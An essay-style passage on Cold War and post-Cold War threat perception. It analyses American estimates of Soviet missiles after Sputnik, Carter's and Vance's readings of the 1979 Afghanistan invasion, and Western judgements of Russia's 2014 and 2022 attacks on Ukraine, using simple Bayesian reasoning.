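Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, used Sputnik to support claims it did not prove. Dulles told the council that the satellite was one of three propaganda moves, along with the announcement of the August missile test and the test of a large hydrogen bomb. That autumn Khrushchev said missiles had made bombers and fighters fit only for museums. He continued this theme in later speeches and private talks with American officials, and Stoertz lists these among the influences on the estimators.

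Economists and game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and would make them whether or not they were true. A government with four missiles would like its opponents to believe it has hundreds, and so would a government with 200, though it has less need to exaggerate. The boast should therefore barely change an estimate of how many missiles the government has.

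The boasts worked because Khrushchev mixed claims that Americans could check with claims that they could not. American stations monitored the test ranges and detected nearly every successful launch. According to the December 1957 estimate, earlier Soviet announcements of this kind had usually rested on real performance. But those announcements concerned tests, and the Americans had no comparable way to check what Soviet factories were making. Sputnik was hard evidence for the claims about tests, but it also gave undeserved credibility to the claims about production. Eisenhower separated the two kinds of claim at his press conference. He accepted that the Soviet rocket had flown a long way, but said of the report that it had landed in its target area that "you can make target areas the size you please".

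### The atomic test of August 1949

The Soviet Union had surprised Americans with a new capability once before, when it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Washington had expected a Soviet bomb, but not so soon. Soviet spies had helped to speed up the work by stealing secrets from the American programme. A frightened Soviet government needed a bomb at least as much as an ambitious one did, so the test was almost no evidence of whether the government was frightened or ambitious.

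Officials were counting on Soviet weakness to keep Moscow cautious, so a Soviet atomic test that came earlier than expected suggested that the caution might end earlier too. The test helped to prompt the review that became NSC-68, but Truman did not act as though his view of Soviet aims had changed. Ojserkis points out that in May 1950 Truman proposed the lowest military budget since 1945 and asked whether it could fall by another half a billion dollars. Ojserkis dates the change in the administration's view of Soviet intentions to the attack on South Korea the next month.

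### Did Americans infer Soviet aims from Soviet rockets?

One of the main theories of threat perception holds that states judge a rival's intentions by its weapons. If that is right, American estimates of Soviet hostility should have risen after Sputnik. The Gaither panel endorsed this method in principle, writing that "intentions may often be deduced" from observations of Soviet capabilities. But there is no record that either the panel or Eisenhower revised their view of Soviet aims because of the satellite.

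In the missile estimates, the agencies mostly inferred Soviet capabilities from what they assumed about Soviet intentions. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a decisive advantage and would seek it as fast as they could, so they forecast a large force. The forecast then looked like evidence of the ambition they had assumed. Yarhi-Milo found the same circular reasoning in American estimates of the 1980s.

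A second test came in 1961, when the expected force shrank by about nine-tenths within months. Anyone who had inferred hostility from the missiles should then have become less worried about Soviet aims, but Stoertz records no such change. The agencies attributed the small force to a technical choice, which was probably at least part of the reason. However, his paper is a history of missile estimates, so he may have left out any change of view about Soviet aims.

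The small force was nevertheless some evidence about Soviet plans. The agencies had identified mid-1961 as the time when the Soviet Union could gain most from rapid deployment, because American bombers and missiles were still on unprotected bases. A government planning a surprise attack would have had a strong reason to accept a clumsy missile to use that opportunity, but the Soviet government let it pass. That counts against a plan for early attack, but much less against long-term ambition, since the same government had more than 200 launchers by mid-1964.

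### Was it prudent to assume the worst?

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, explained in a draft briefing in February 1961 that the agencies gave numbers because the military needed them for its plans. Their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and they would have declined to guess about a less important weapon. Others thought it safer to estimate high. At a National Security Council meeting in 1958, one participant said that it "might be well" to overestimate Soviet capabilities, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of discussion at the 365th NSC meeting of the NSC*. George Kistiakowsky, a scientist who had just briefed the council, answered that he and his colleagues had made every effort to avoid doing so.

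The case for caution is serious, because an estimate that was too high would waste money, while one that was too low might leave the United States unable to retaliate. Caution easily justifies some of the Gaither panel's proposals. Keeping more bombers ready to take off and spreading them over more airfields would protect them from the bombers the Soviets already had and from even a handful of missiles, so neither measure depended on a forecast of 500 ICBMs.

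The case for 600 American ICBMs depended much more on that forecast, and building them carried a risk. The panel noted that an American surprise attack might almost completely disarm the Soviet long-range bomber force. Soviet leaders who knew this would have had reason to see a large new missile force as preparation for such an attack. Secretary of State Dulles added that money spent on missiles and shelters would not be available for the economic contest with Moscow, in which he thought the Soviet Union could make enormous gains.

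Analysts should also report their best guess and leave the safety margin to the planner. Suppose the best guess is 50 missiles and the planner wants to be safe against three times that number. He should prepare for 150. If the analysts have already raised their figure to 150 to be safe, and he does not know it, he will prepare for 450.

The agencies said they were giving their honest judgement, and there is little sign that they padded it on purpose. Their more serious fault was making the range too narrow. Kent admitted that nobody knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but the range for mid-1961 was 140 to 200. A range that began at a handful would have matched the evidence better and still allowed Eisenhower to protect the bombers.

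## The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979

On 24 December 1979 the Soviet Union began to fly combat troops into Afghanistan, a poor and mountainous country on its southern border. Three days later Soviet special forces stormed a palace outside Kabul and killed the Afghan president, Hafizullah Amin. Moscow replaced him with Babrak Karmal, another Communist. By the end of January the force had grown to about 105,000, according to *Oil Fueled?* (2013), an article on the reasons for the Soviet decision. Unlike Sputnik, which had taught Americans a good deal about Soviet rockets and almost nothing about Soviet aims, the invasion taught them mainly about aims, since nobody had doubted that the Soviet army could occupy a weak neighbour.

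President Jimmy Carter decided within days of the invasion that he had misjudged the Soviet Union. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had thought for well over a year that it was expansionist. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still believed after the invasion that the Soviet Union was not expansionist.

### Ethiopia and the brigade in Cuba

In 1977 Carter, Vance and Brzezinski had all hoped to continue détente, the easing of superpower tension that had begun around 1970. Yarhi-Milo finds that Carter and Vance then thought the Soviet Union was at worst opportunistic. Brzezinski was warier, but in his private weekly reports to Carter he too expressed hope that Moscow would stay fairly cooperative.

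Early in 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army. In January Brzezinski wrote that Moscow might be acting by design or only taking an opportunity. On 17 February he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, but left out Soviet weapons. By March he had concluded that the Soviet Union was in Ethiopia "because it has a larger design in mind". Vance thought Moscow was exploiting targets of opportunity, "within the bounds of acceptable competition". Carter wavered between the two views. His public statements grew harsher, and in May Vance was worried enough about Brzezinski's influence to ask for a formal review of policy. But in November Carter still regarded Soviet conduct in the region as opportunism.

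By early 1979 Brzezinski firmly believed in a Soviet "grand design". That year reports that Moscow had placed a combat brigade in Cuba caused panic in Washington, until officials realised that the brigade had been there since 1962. Brzezinski took it as another sign of expansionism, while Carter and Vance were unmoved. Carter and Vance were right on this, because a brigade that had been in Cuba for seventeen years was no evidence of new ambitions. It surprised Washington only because American officials had forgotten it was there.

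### Why Carter changed his mind and Vance did not

Carter told ABC News on 31 December that he had learned more from the invasion about how Soviet leaders thought than in his whole presidency before it. On 20 January 1980 he said it had made "a more dramatic change in my opinion" of Soviet goals than anything else in his term. He now thought the Soviet Union was expansionist. Vance called the invasion an aberration, and in March he was still arguing that the main Soviet motive was defensive and that Moscow had no long-term ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan.

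Suppose that before the invasion Carter and Vance each gave a 20% chance that the Soviet Union was expansionist, and that afterwards Carter put it at 80% and Vance at 30%. Carter must then have thought an expansionist Soviet Union 16 times as likely to invade as a non-expansionist one, and Vance only 1.7 times as likely.

Carter and Vance may instead have started with different priors. "Opportunistic" is a broad label, and Carter's trust had been wearing away since the spring of 1978. If he had reached 35% by December while Vance was at 15%, a shared likelihood ratio of 4 would take Carter to 68% and Vance to 41%. They would end up on opposite sides of the question while agreeing about the evidence. But Vance's estimate would then have nearly tripled, and he gave no hint of having become more worried about Soviet aims. Different priors can therefore explain some of the gap between the two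 men, but not why Vance's view stayed the same.

So Carter and Vance must have disagreed about how likely each kind of Soviet government was to invade, and their explanations support this. Carter said that the Soviets had used "their own massive troops" to invade a previously nonaligned, independent and deeply religious country, and that this was a radical departure from their policy since the Second World War. Opportunists take easy gains, so on Carter's description an opportunist would have been very unlikely to invade. Vance thought the Soviets were reacting expediently to trouble on their own border, which a cautious state might do about as readily as an ambitious one.

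Moscow was trying to keep a client government in power as well as to gain control of the country. Afghanistan had in practice stopped being nonaligned in April 1978, when Communist officers killed the president and brought their party to power. MacEachin, who followed the crisis as an American analyst and later ran the CIA's analytical branch, writes in *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* that at least 2,500 Soviet military advisers were in the country by the end of June 1979. By his account, a rebellion had by then taken at least half the country from the government.

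But the Soviet Union had let many client governments fall. *Oil Fueled?* lists left-wing governments in Indonesia, Algeria, Ghana, Mali and Chile that fell without much reaction from Moscow. Yarhi-Milo cites a dataset in which the Soviets intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980 but used direct military force only in Ethiopia and Afghanistan. The invasion was also their first direct use of force to restore a friendly regime outside the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe. This supports Carter's view that the act was out of character. It gives weaker support to his conclusion, because an act can be rare for every type of state, and none of the clients Moscow abandoned in those five countries bordered the Soviet Union. A ratio as high as 16 looks hard to defend, but one below 2 also seems too low for an act whose consequences American analysts had thought Moscow would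 not accept.

Yarhi-Milo thinks Carter's feelings about Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, partly explain his reaction to the invasion. The two had met in Vienna in June 1979 to sign SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and Carter proudly told Congress that they had gained a better sense of each other "as leaders and as men". After the invasion, Brezhnev told him that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Soviet soldiers had just killed the head of that government, and Carter took the message as an insult to his intelligence. He wrote in his diary that the Soviets "were not to be trusted". Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose study Yarhi-Milo cites, argue that an "egocentric bias" led Carter to exaggerate how far he was personally the target.

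This fits the pattern among the three men, since the one who had most recently vouched for Brezhnev changed his mind the most. But it is only one case, and the feeling did not have to lead to Carter's conclusion. George Kennan, whose theory of Soviet probing had influenced readings of the Korean War, used nearly the same words as Carter in February 1980. *Reassessing Soviet Motives for Invading Afghanistan* (Gibbs, 2006) quotes him calling the Soviet pretext an insult to the intelligence of even Moscow's most credulous followers. Kennan nevertheless concluded that the impulse behind the invasion was defensive. He treated the lie as a separate matter, which seems right. It was good evidence that Brezhnev's next assurance would be worth little, but weak evidence of what Moscow wanted next, since almost any government that overthrew a neighbour would claim that somebody had invited it.

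Domestic politics gave Carter a reason to sound tough whatever he believed. He faced an election in November 1980, Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran, and SALT II was already in trouble in the Senate. The Committee on the Present Danger, which had lobbied since 1976 for a more alarmed view of Soviet aims, treated the invasion as proof that it had been right. But Carter wrote much the same in his diary as he said on television, and he told Hamilton Jordan, his chief of staff, that the invasion raised "grave questions about Soviet intentions". Politics probably explains the force of his response better than it explains the change in his opinion.

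Carter may also have had a better reason than anger. Brzezinski had been telling him for nearly two years that the Soviets were expansionist, and on 19 September 1979 he warned Carter that an invasion of Afghanistan was becoming more probable. When it happened, Carter could reasonably give more weight to Brzezinski's judgement, and his public explanation followed Brzezinski's reasoning closely. But anyone could have made that forecast by watching the Afghan government collapse, so its success did not confirm a Soviet grand design. Brzezinski himself had reason to change his estimate only slightly. If he was already 80% sure that the Soviets were expansionist, and thought the invasion four times as probable if they were than if they were not, it should have raised his confidence only to 94%.

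Yarhi-Milo finds moderate support in this case for the theory that observers learn from costly acts. Brzezinski changed his mind about Soviet intentions over Ethiopia and Carter did so only over Afghanistan, but Vance did not change his mind over either. Vance's response also fits poorly with Mercer's theory, because he attributed a very unwelcome act to circumstances.

### What the intelligence agencies expected

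The intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions largely from Soviet weapons. In the late 1970s analysts thought that by 1980 or 1981 Soviet missiles would be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missiles in their silos. A 1978 estimate predicted that assertive Soviet behaviour would probably last as long as Moscow thought its strength was growing and the West's was declining. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets opportunistic, while the military agencies thought them expansionist. But Yarhi-Milo finds that the agencies that rated Soviet power higher also rated Soviet aims as more aggressive, and that the agencies hardly ever cited Soviet actions such as the intervention in Ethiopia. When Brzezinski reported in October 1977 that Soviet forces were growing beyond what deterrence required, he did not infer Soviet aims from this and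 wrote that "we do not know why".

The invasion changed estimates of this kind very little. In 1980 the agencies repeated that Moscow believed the military balance was shifting in its favor, and that Soviet foreign policy would become more aggressive as the Soviet advantage grew.

On 14 September 1979 Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, alerted President Carter that Soviet leaders might be "on the threshold of a decision" to commit their own forces in Afghanistan. He expected any intervention to be gradual. Two weeks later the US intelligence agencies jointly described two options for Moscow. It could send anything from a few battalions to one or two airborne divisions to guard Kabul and strengthen the Afghan army, or it could take over the war itself, which would require more than the five divisions already stationed near the border. The agencies judged, without dissent,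 that Moscow would rather abandon the Afghan Communists than fight a war on that scale.

The force that invaded was between these two sizes, with two ground divisions and units from at least two airborne divisions. MacEachin thinks this is why the analysts failed to anticipate the invasion. They had watched these units prepare on and off since March, but the preparations matched neither of the cases they had in mind, so they kept finding other explanations. Most thought the airborne troops were on alert to protect Soviet citizens in Kabul. Some thought the ground divisions were preparing in response to the crisis in Iran.

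On 10 December analysts learned that a Soviet motorised battalion had arrived at Bagram, an air base near Kabul. At a meeting the next day most of the senior analysts again said that it was there for security. A few pointed out that it had brought anti-aircraft guns. The rebels had no aircraft, and the only planes within reach that might attack Soviet troops belonged to the Afghan air force, so Moscow might be preparing to fight the army it was supposed to be helping. The guns were weaker evidence than they look in hindsight, because a battalion may bring its standard equipment wherever it goes. But their presence was still more likely if Moscow was planning to overthrow Amin than if it was guarding an airfield.

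On 19 December the agencies warned that the Soviets were likely to send more troops soon and might be preparing a much larger reinforcement. Three days later the head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, telephoned Brzezinski to say there was "no doubt" of a major intervention within 72 hours. But the daily intelligence reports kept describing a gradual build-up until 28 December, when Amin was already dead.

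In the long-range estimates, the agencies inferred Soviet aims from Soviet forces. In the autumn of 1979 they did the opposite, interpreting the forces they observed according to a firm opinion about what Moscow wanted. The most likely reason is the difference in time horizon. Nobody can observe a country's aims ten years ahead, so analysts relied on the missiles they could count. For a decision only weeks away, they had a plausible theory of what Moscow would gain and lose, and they trusted it too much.

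The analysts' theory that the consequences of invading would deter Moscow was not foolish. A joke went round the CIA afterwards that the analysts had got it right and the Soviets had got it wrong. MacEachin gives the joke some support, since Soviet leaders had raised the same consequences with each other.

Soviet concealment and American misjudgment both contributed to the surprise. The Soviets smuggled special forces into Kabul, and on 17 December the American ambassador in Moscow reported that a deputy foreign minister had dismissed questions about the deployments as "inventions". But the divisions on the border had been in plain view, and to the extent that the Americans were surprised because they misread them, their surprise was not evidence of Soviet hostility.

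### Czechoslovakia, August 1968

In August 1968 the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia, another country with a Communist government, to stop liberal reforms. It used a considerably larger force than the one that entered Afghanistan in December 1979. President Lyndon Johnson dropped plans for a summit meeting, but the invasion hardly interrupted détente. Arms talks opened in November 1969, and in May 1972 Richard Nixon went to Moscow to sign the first agreement limiting strategic weapons.

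The simplest explanation is that the invasion of Czechoslovakia was weaker evidence of expansionism. A Soviet government that wanted only to keep its bloc had a strong reason to invade, and so did one that wanted to expand. Suppose the first had a 60% chance of invading and the second 75%. The ratio is then 1.25, and an observer who gave expansionism a 25% chance beforehand should raise that only to 29%. Western governments might be appalled by the invasion, but they had long treated Czechoslovakia as part of the Soviet sphere and learned little from the invasion about where Moscow would go next.

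Afghanistan was formally outside that sphere. *Oil Fueled?* argues that Soviet leaders saw it in much the same way. They considered Czechoslovakia an industrial socialist state in the region that mattered most to them, whereas they called Afghanistan "still feudal", and it was never formally a member of the socialist camp. If Moscow saw it that way, Carter was right to treat the 1979 invasion as a new kind of act.

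In practice, American officials had conceded Afghanistan to Soviet influence for decades. In 1954 the CIA's director remarked that the Soviets saw the country much as the United States saw Guatemala. A National Security Council paper from the same year considered how to respond if the Soviets attacked Afghanistan. Gibbs points out that it recommended diplomacy and perhaps the United Nations, and did not mention American military action. By the standards of 1954, an invasion would have been deplorable but would not have revealed much new about Soviet aims.

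Much of the difference between the American reactions in 1968 and 1979 probably had causes other than the evidence about Soviet intentions. In 1968 the United States was fighting in Vietnam, and both governments wanted arms talks. By December 1979 détente was already failing. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later said that relations had been very bad, with only a lull around the Vienna summit. On 12 December NATO had decided to place new American missiles in Europe. The Shah of Iran, America's main ally near the Persian Gulf, had fallen from power earlier in the year, so Soviet troops next door to Iran looked more dangerous than they would have a few years before. These changes gave the United States better reasons to react strongly, even if it drew the same inference about Soviet aims as in 1968.

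### The Politburo reverses itself

The Soviet records on Afghanistan are fuller than those on Korea. On 17 March 1979 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, met to discuss a mutiny in the Afghan city of Herat and a request for Soviet troops. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, said that they must under no circumstances lose Afghanistan, and the others seemed inclined to agree. The next day they all opposed sending troops. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said that only Soviet bayonets could save the revolution and that using them was "entirely inadmissible". Gromyko said that Soviet soldiers would be shooting at the Afghan people and that years of work on détente and arms control would be lost. In return, he said, they would gain a backward country with "inconsequential weight in international affairs".

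Soviet leaders continued to hold back through the summer, refusing all the requests for combat troops or aircrews that Gibbs traces to April, May, July and August. But they did not rule out force permanently. MacEachin notes that on 19 March Brezhnev said only that the time was not right, and that Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, got permission to bring two divisions near the border to readiness. The same two divisions crossed it in December. At the end of June the Politburo also approved sending an airborne battalion, disguised as aircraft maintenance staff, to Bagram.

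The Afghan leadership changed. The Communist party had two warring factions, and Amin belonged to the more radical one. Moscow blamed him for purges and reforms that were driving the country to revolt, and encouraged President Nur Mohammed Taraki to get rid of him. On 14 September guards shot at Amin as he arrived for a meeting at the presidential palace. He escaped, seized power and had Taraki killed. MacEachin, drawing on a KGB archivist's notes from secret files, concludes that Soviet officials were closely involved in the manoeuvres before the shooting.

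That left Moscow dealing with Amin, who knew it had tried to remove him. In early December Andropov wrote privately to Brezhnev that Amin was meeting secretly with Americans, had promised tribal leaders a policy of neutrality and might turn to the West. He reported that Karmal and other exiles had asked for help in overthrowing Amin, and that the two Soviet battalions in Kabul could provide it. He wanted a larger force on the border only as insurance. The letter appears in the Norwegian Nobel Institute's *The Intervention in Afghanistan and the Fall of Détente* (1996), the transcript of a September 1995 conference at Lysebu, Norway, where former Soviet and American officials compared memories and documents. According to Dobrynin, who read the letter out there, Andropov and Ustinov told Brezhnev on 8 December that if Afghanistan were lost, the Americans might station short-range missiles there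 and aim them at Kazakhstan and Siberia.

These fears were mostly unfounded. Gibbs finds no sign in the records that the United States was considering an alliance with Amin. Carter had secretly authorised money and non-military supplies for the Afghan rebels in July 1979, which gave Moscow some grounds for suspicion. But those rebels were fighting Amin's government, so the aid was evidence against Andropov's claim that Amin was an American agent. Andropov seems to have made much the same mistake as Carter. With a vivid picture of betrayal in mind, he read a local leader's struggle to survive as part of the rival superpower's plan.

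*Oil Fueled?* concludes that Moscow invaded by choice rather than in self-defense. It argues that the rebels were weak and divided and that Amin was not about to change sides. It suggests that oil money had made the leadership bold. The price of oil rose from $17.50 a barrel in January 1979 to $40 in November, when the Soviet Union was producing nearly 18% of the world's supply.

The article argues persuasively that the danger was smaller than Soviet leaders claimed, but they could still have feared it. Andropov described his fears in a private letter, so he wasn't trying to impress the public, though he may have exaggerated to persuade Brezhnev. The role of oil is harder to judge. Leaders seldom write down that wealth has made them reckless, and the Soviet documents that Gibbs and MacEachin quote are about Amin.

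### The Persian Gulf

Many Americans thought the invasion was a step towards the Persian Gulf's oil. Carter wrote in his memoirs that a successful takeover would give the Soviets "a deep penetration between Iran and Pakistan" and threaten the Gulf's oilfields and shipping lanes. If the Gulf had been a Soviet goal, Soviet leaders should have mentioned it as a benefit when they weighed an invasion.

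Gibbs searched the two main collections of Soviet documents in English and found no mention of such an aim. Gromyko's remarks in March are the best evidence, because he was listing gains and losses among colleagues and found hardly any gains. At Lysebu, Dobrynin said he had never heard Brezhnev, Gromyko or Andropov mention a grand design. Brzezinski had spoken publicly of an "arc of crisis" around the Indian Ocean, and Dobrynin recalled Brezhnev asking him where it was.

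Dobrynin is not an ideal witness. He also told the conference that in March 1979 nobody had mentioned sending troops, but the minutes show that the Politburo discussed it at length. Historians have no minutes of the meeting on 12 December at which a few leaders formally approved the invasion, only a short handwritten note that avoids naming Afghanistan. MacEachin adds that Moscow released an unusually large number of papers about refusing Afghan requests, which suit its claim that it invaded reluctantly.

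Because of these gaps, finding no plan to reach the Gulf in the released papers is weaker evidence that none existed, but it is still evidence. Suppose a plan would have left some trace in those papers 70% of the time, and that no trace would appear without a plan. Finding no trace should then multiply the odds against a plan by a little over 3. Later events are also evidence against a plan, since Soviet troops did not enter Iran or Pakistan and left Afghanistan in 1989. American threats may have deterred them, but they were also failing to win the war in Afghanistan.

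The records support Vance's reading more than Carter's, though they do not show that the Soviet Union was a status quo power. Dobrynin thought that ideology had been the main reason for Soviet involvement after the coup of 1978, and Brezhnev had insisted that helping revolutions abroad was compatible with détente. Moscow welcomed new clients when it could gain them with little effort, but it took on a heavy burden in Afghanistan because it was afraid of losing a client it already had.

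### Frightened states can be dangerous too

Gibbs goes further and concludes that the invasion was no threat to Western security, but that doesn't follow from the motive. A government that overthrows a neighbour because it imagines foreign missiles there may do the same to the next neighbour, and once it has moved its army forward it has a new frontier to worry about. Pakistan, which was sheltering and arming the rebels whom the Soviets now had to fight, had good reason to feel less safe after December 1979, whatever Andropov's motives.

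Vance seems to have understood that an adversary's motives could be defensive and still leave open how far it would go. Around 20 January 1980 he asked Dobrynin privately whether Soviet troops would go into Iran or Pakistan. Dobrynin, who had just come from Moscow, gave his word that there was no such intention as of two days earlier. He could have said the same if it were false, and Vance could not check it.

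Moscow's motive matters for predicting where the danger lies and what will reduce it. If Moscow wanted the Gulf, the next target was Iran's oil, and a firm threat was the best protection. If it feared hostile governments on its border, the risk was greatest wherever a client was failing or an American base seemed likely, and threats might increase that risk. Geography weakened the case for the Gulf motive. The Soviet Union already had a long border with Iran, so an army bound for the Gulf did not have to cross Afghanistan, although airfields in southern Afghanistan would have brought Soviet aircraft closer to the Strait of Hormuz.

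On 23 January 1980 Carter announced that the United States would use force if necessary to stop any outside power from gaining control of the Gulf region, a policy that became known as the Carter Doctrine. This was reasonable even on Vance's estimate of Soviet intentions. Losing the Gulf would have done so much harm that a small chance of it justified a warning, and a Soviet government that had no intention of seizing the oil lost nothing by heeding the warning.

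The case for shelving SALT II is weaker. In early January Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, which would have limited each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers. A limit on an adversary's missiles is worth more when the adversary turns out to be more dangerous, provided that each side can check that the other is complying. Carter's practical excuse was that he thought the invasion had destroyed any chance of getting the votes. Both governments largely kept to the treaty's limits for several years anyway, which suggests that their reasons for valuing it had little to do with trust.

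Carter also raised the defence budget, cut grain sales to the Soviet Union and organised a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The National Security Archive's *The Intervention in Afghanistan and the fall of Détente*, an introduction to the Lysebu papers, describes an administration "of two minds" about the Soviets until the invasion settled the argument in Brzezinski's favour. Vance resigned in April 1980 over the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, which left nobody of his rank to argue against Brzezinski.

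American aid to the Afghan rebels, worth a few hundred thousand dollars before the invasion, grew into the largest operation in the CIA's history. In 1998 Brzezinski claimed that the early aid had been meant to draw the Soviets into a trap. Brzezinski may well have been boasting, since the journalist Steve Coll found no hint of this in what he wrote just after the invasion. Andropov had recommended the invasion to prevent American plans for Afghanistan, and the weapons now coming over the border from Pakistan must have looked to Soviet leaders like proof that he had been right about those plans. But most of the plans dated from after the invasion.

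## Russia's attacks on Ukraine, 2014 and 2022

In late February 2014 armed men without insignia seized government buildings and military bases in Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula where Russia kept its Black Sea Fleet. Russia at first denied they were its soldiers, and in March it annexed the peninsula. On 24 February 2022 the Russian army invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south and tried to take the capital, Kyiv. Vladimir Putin ordered both attacks. Historians have Soviet records on Korea and Afghanistan, but nobody outside the Kremlin has the equivalent for Ukraine, so any judgement of what Putin intended is less certain.

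### Three readings of Crimea

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 stunned most American and European observers, according to *Russian Foreign Policy in Historical and Current Context*, by Oliker, Chivvis and colleagues. It came just after protests had driven out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych, and experts disagreed about how much his removal contributed to the annexation.

Mearsheimer (2014), in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault*, applied his offensive realism to the case and blamed the West. He argued that the root cause was the enlargement of NATO, the American-led alliance, as part of a wider effort by NATO and the European Union to move Ukraine out of Russia's orbit. In his opening paragraphs, reprinted by IENE under the same title, he also described the view he was attacking, that Putin had long wanted to revive the Soviet empire and that the fall of Yanukovych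 was only a pretext.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman saw less planning in Russia's seizure of Crimea. He describes it as "an improvised gambit" in *The Russian Gambler*, a copy of his essay *Why Putin took Crimea*, which calls it the most consequential decision of Putin's sixteen years in power.

| Reading | Cause of the seizure | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive reaction | The West was drawing Ukraine away from Russia | More force if Ukraine kept moving west, little elsewhere |
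| Improvisation | Yanukovych fell and Putin gambled | More gambles, at times and places that are hard to predict |
| Imperial recovery | Putin wanted the Soviet empire back | Attacks on the rest of Ukraine, then perhaps on other countries |

Treisman argues against the defensive reading by pointing out that Ukraine was not about to join NATO. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, opposed any practical step towards membership, and President Barack Obama had taken none. In October 2013 NATO's secretary-general announced that Ukraine would not join in 2014. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, argues that enlargement does not explain why Putin acted when he did, because NATO had been enlarging since the 1990s and had officially discussed Ukrainian membership since 2008.

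Mearsheimer can answer that NATO enlargement created the fear and the change of government in Kyiv triggered it. In *John Mearsheimer on why the West is principally responsible*, written after the 2022 invasion, he called the seizure of Crimea an impulsive response to what he regards as a coup. He and Treisman therefore agree that Putin improvised, but differ over how much NATO had to do with it. In *Moscow's Choice*, Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, agreed with neither entirely. He thought Mearsheimer's realism explained at best some aspects of thirty years of relations with Russia.

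The lack of preparation counts against the idea that Putin was following a timetable for imperial expansion, but much less against the idea that he had imperial ambitions, because an ambitious leader may wait for an opening and then improvise.

On 4 March 2014 Putin suggested at a press conference that Russia had no plans to seize eastern Ukraine. Western governments were quick to accept this reassurance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2014) describes widespread relief in Western capitals. Soon afterwards Russia was supporting a separatist war in eastern Ukraine, partly in secret. Putin may have been lying, or he may have seen another opportunity and changed his mind. Either way, the statement deserved little weight, because he could easily make it without meaning it or go back on it later.

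### Western policy from 2014 to 2021

Over the next seven years the United States and its allies mostly treated Putin as an opportunist they could contain. They imposed sanctions and excluded Russia from the G8 group of leading economies. In 2017 NATO stationed multinational battalions in Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The battalions were too small to stop a Russian army, but an attack on any of the four countries would now kill soldiers from several other NATO members.

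The United States and its allies did much less for Ukraine. The United States eventually supplied anti-tank missiles, but none of them promised to fight, and Germany supported Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, until February 2022. This policy made sense if Putin would take only what he could get easily, but it was too weak if he wanted all of Ukraine. If Mearsheimer was right, it also kept provoking Russia without protecting Ukraine, which would suffer the consequences.

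In *Putin's Pivot*, Treisman (2018) recalls that experts had wondered whether Crimea was an aberration or a sign of things to come, and thinks Putin's later behavior had made the answer clear by 2018. Putin had kept taking risks without planning how to get out of them, had left much of the work to outsiders and had threatened force freely. Treisman adds that this had worked quite well, at least in the short run. Success gives a leader reason to take bigger risks, so anyone who accepted this account should have expected something larger than Crimea, though not necessarily an invasion of the whole country.

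### Why Washington believed it and Paris did not

Three months before the invasion, CIA director William Burns and the American ambassador, John Sullivan, went to Moscow. They told Putin's adviser Nikolai Patrushev that they knew of Russia's plans and that the West would respond severely. According to Massicot (2023), Patrushev said nothing about an invasion but looked them in the eye, which Burns took to mean that the Russian army could achieve what it wanted. Burns and Sullivan told President Joe Biden that Moscow had decided to invade.

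Russia's apparent confidence was weak evidence that it would invade, since a government that was bluffing would have wanted to seem just as confident. The troop build-up was not decisive either, because a government that only wants to extract concessions also needs an army that its opponents can see. Russia had also massed troops in the spring of 2021, and had then withdrawn many of them. The Intercept (2022) reported in March that Russia had done little to hide its build-up over the previous year, but that Putin's intentions were much harder to determine.

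Secret orders are better evidence, because a bluff does not require them. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept that they doubted the United States could listen to Putin himself, and thought it had more likely intercepted communications among other officials and officers, more of whom had to know about the plan as it advanced. Shortly before the invasion, American officials said that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed, and Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided on war.

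Foreign governments and outside experts had to take much of this on trust. The United States and Britain published an unusual amount of intelligence, but they could not reveal their sources, and many people remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* reports that critics compared the repeated warnings to the boy who cried wolf. The warnings were also hard to disprove, because if no invasion had come, American officials could have said that publicity had prevented it.

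The French armed forces reached a different judgement. Their chief, General Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought the conquest of Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ukraine's own government doubted until the last hours that a full-scale attack was coming.

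Burkhard's analysts were right about how much an invasion would harm Russia, but Putin's decision depended on how much harm he expected. *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*, a press investigation based on official sources, found that the FSB, Russia's security service, had promoted a plan to topple the Ukrainian government within days. CIA analysts had made a mistake similar to that of Burkhard's analysts when they assessed the Soviet threat to Afghanistan in 1979.

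The Americans overestimated the Russian army. The Intercept (2022) reported in October that American intelligence had expected Kyiv to fall in a week or two at most, and that the CIA had been planning to support a Ukrainian insurgency after a Russian victory. This error may have made the invasion easier to predict. Suppose Putin had an 80% chance of attacking if he expected a short war and a 5% chance if he did not. An analyst who was 80% sure that Putin expected a short war would put the chance of invasion at 65%. An analyst who was only 20% sure would put the chance of invasion at 20%. Because Russia did invade, the first analyst's forecast would be more accurate, even if the war was bound to be long.

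### The same invasion, revised before or after

The 2022 invasion shocked the French and German governments but confirmed what American and British officials had been saying for months. Both groups can reach the same conclusion about Russia's intentions by applying Bayes' rule, but at different times.

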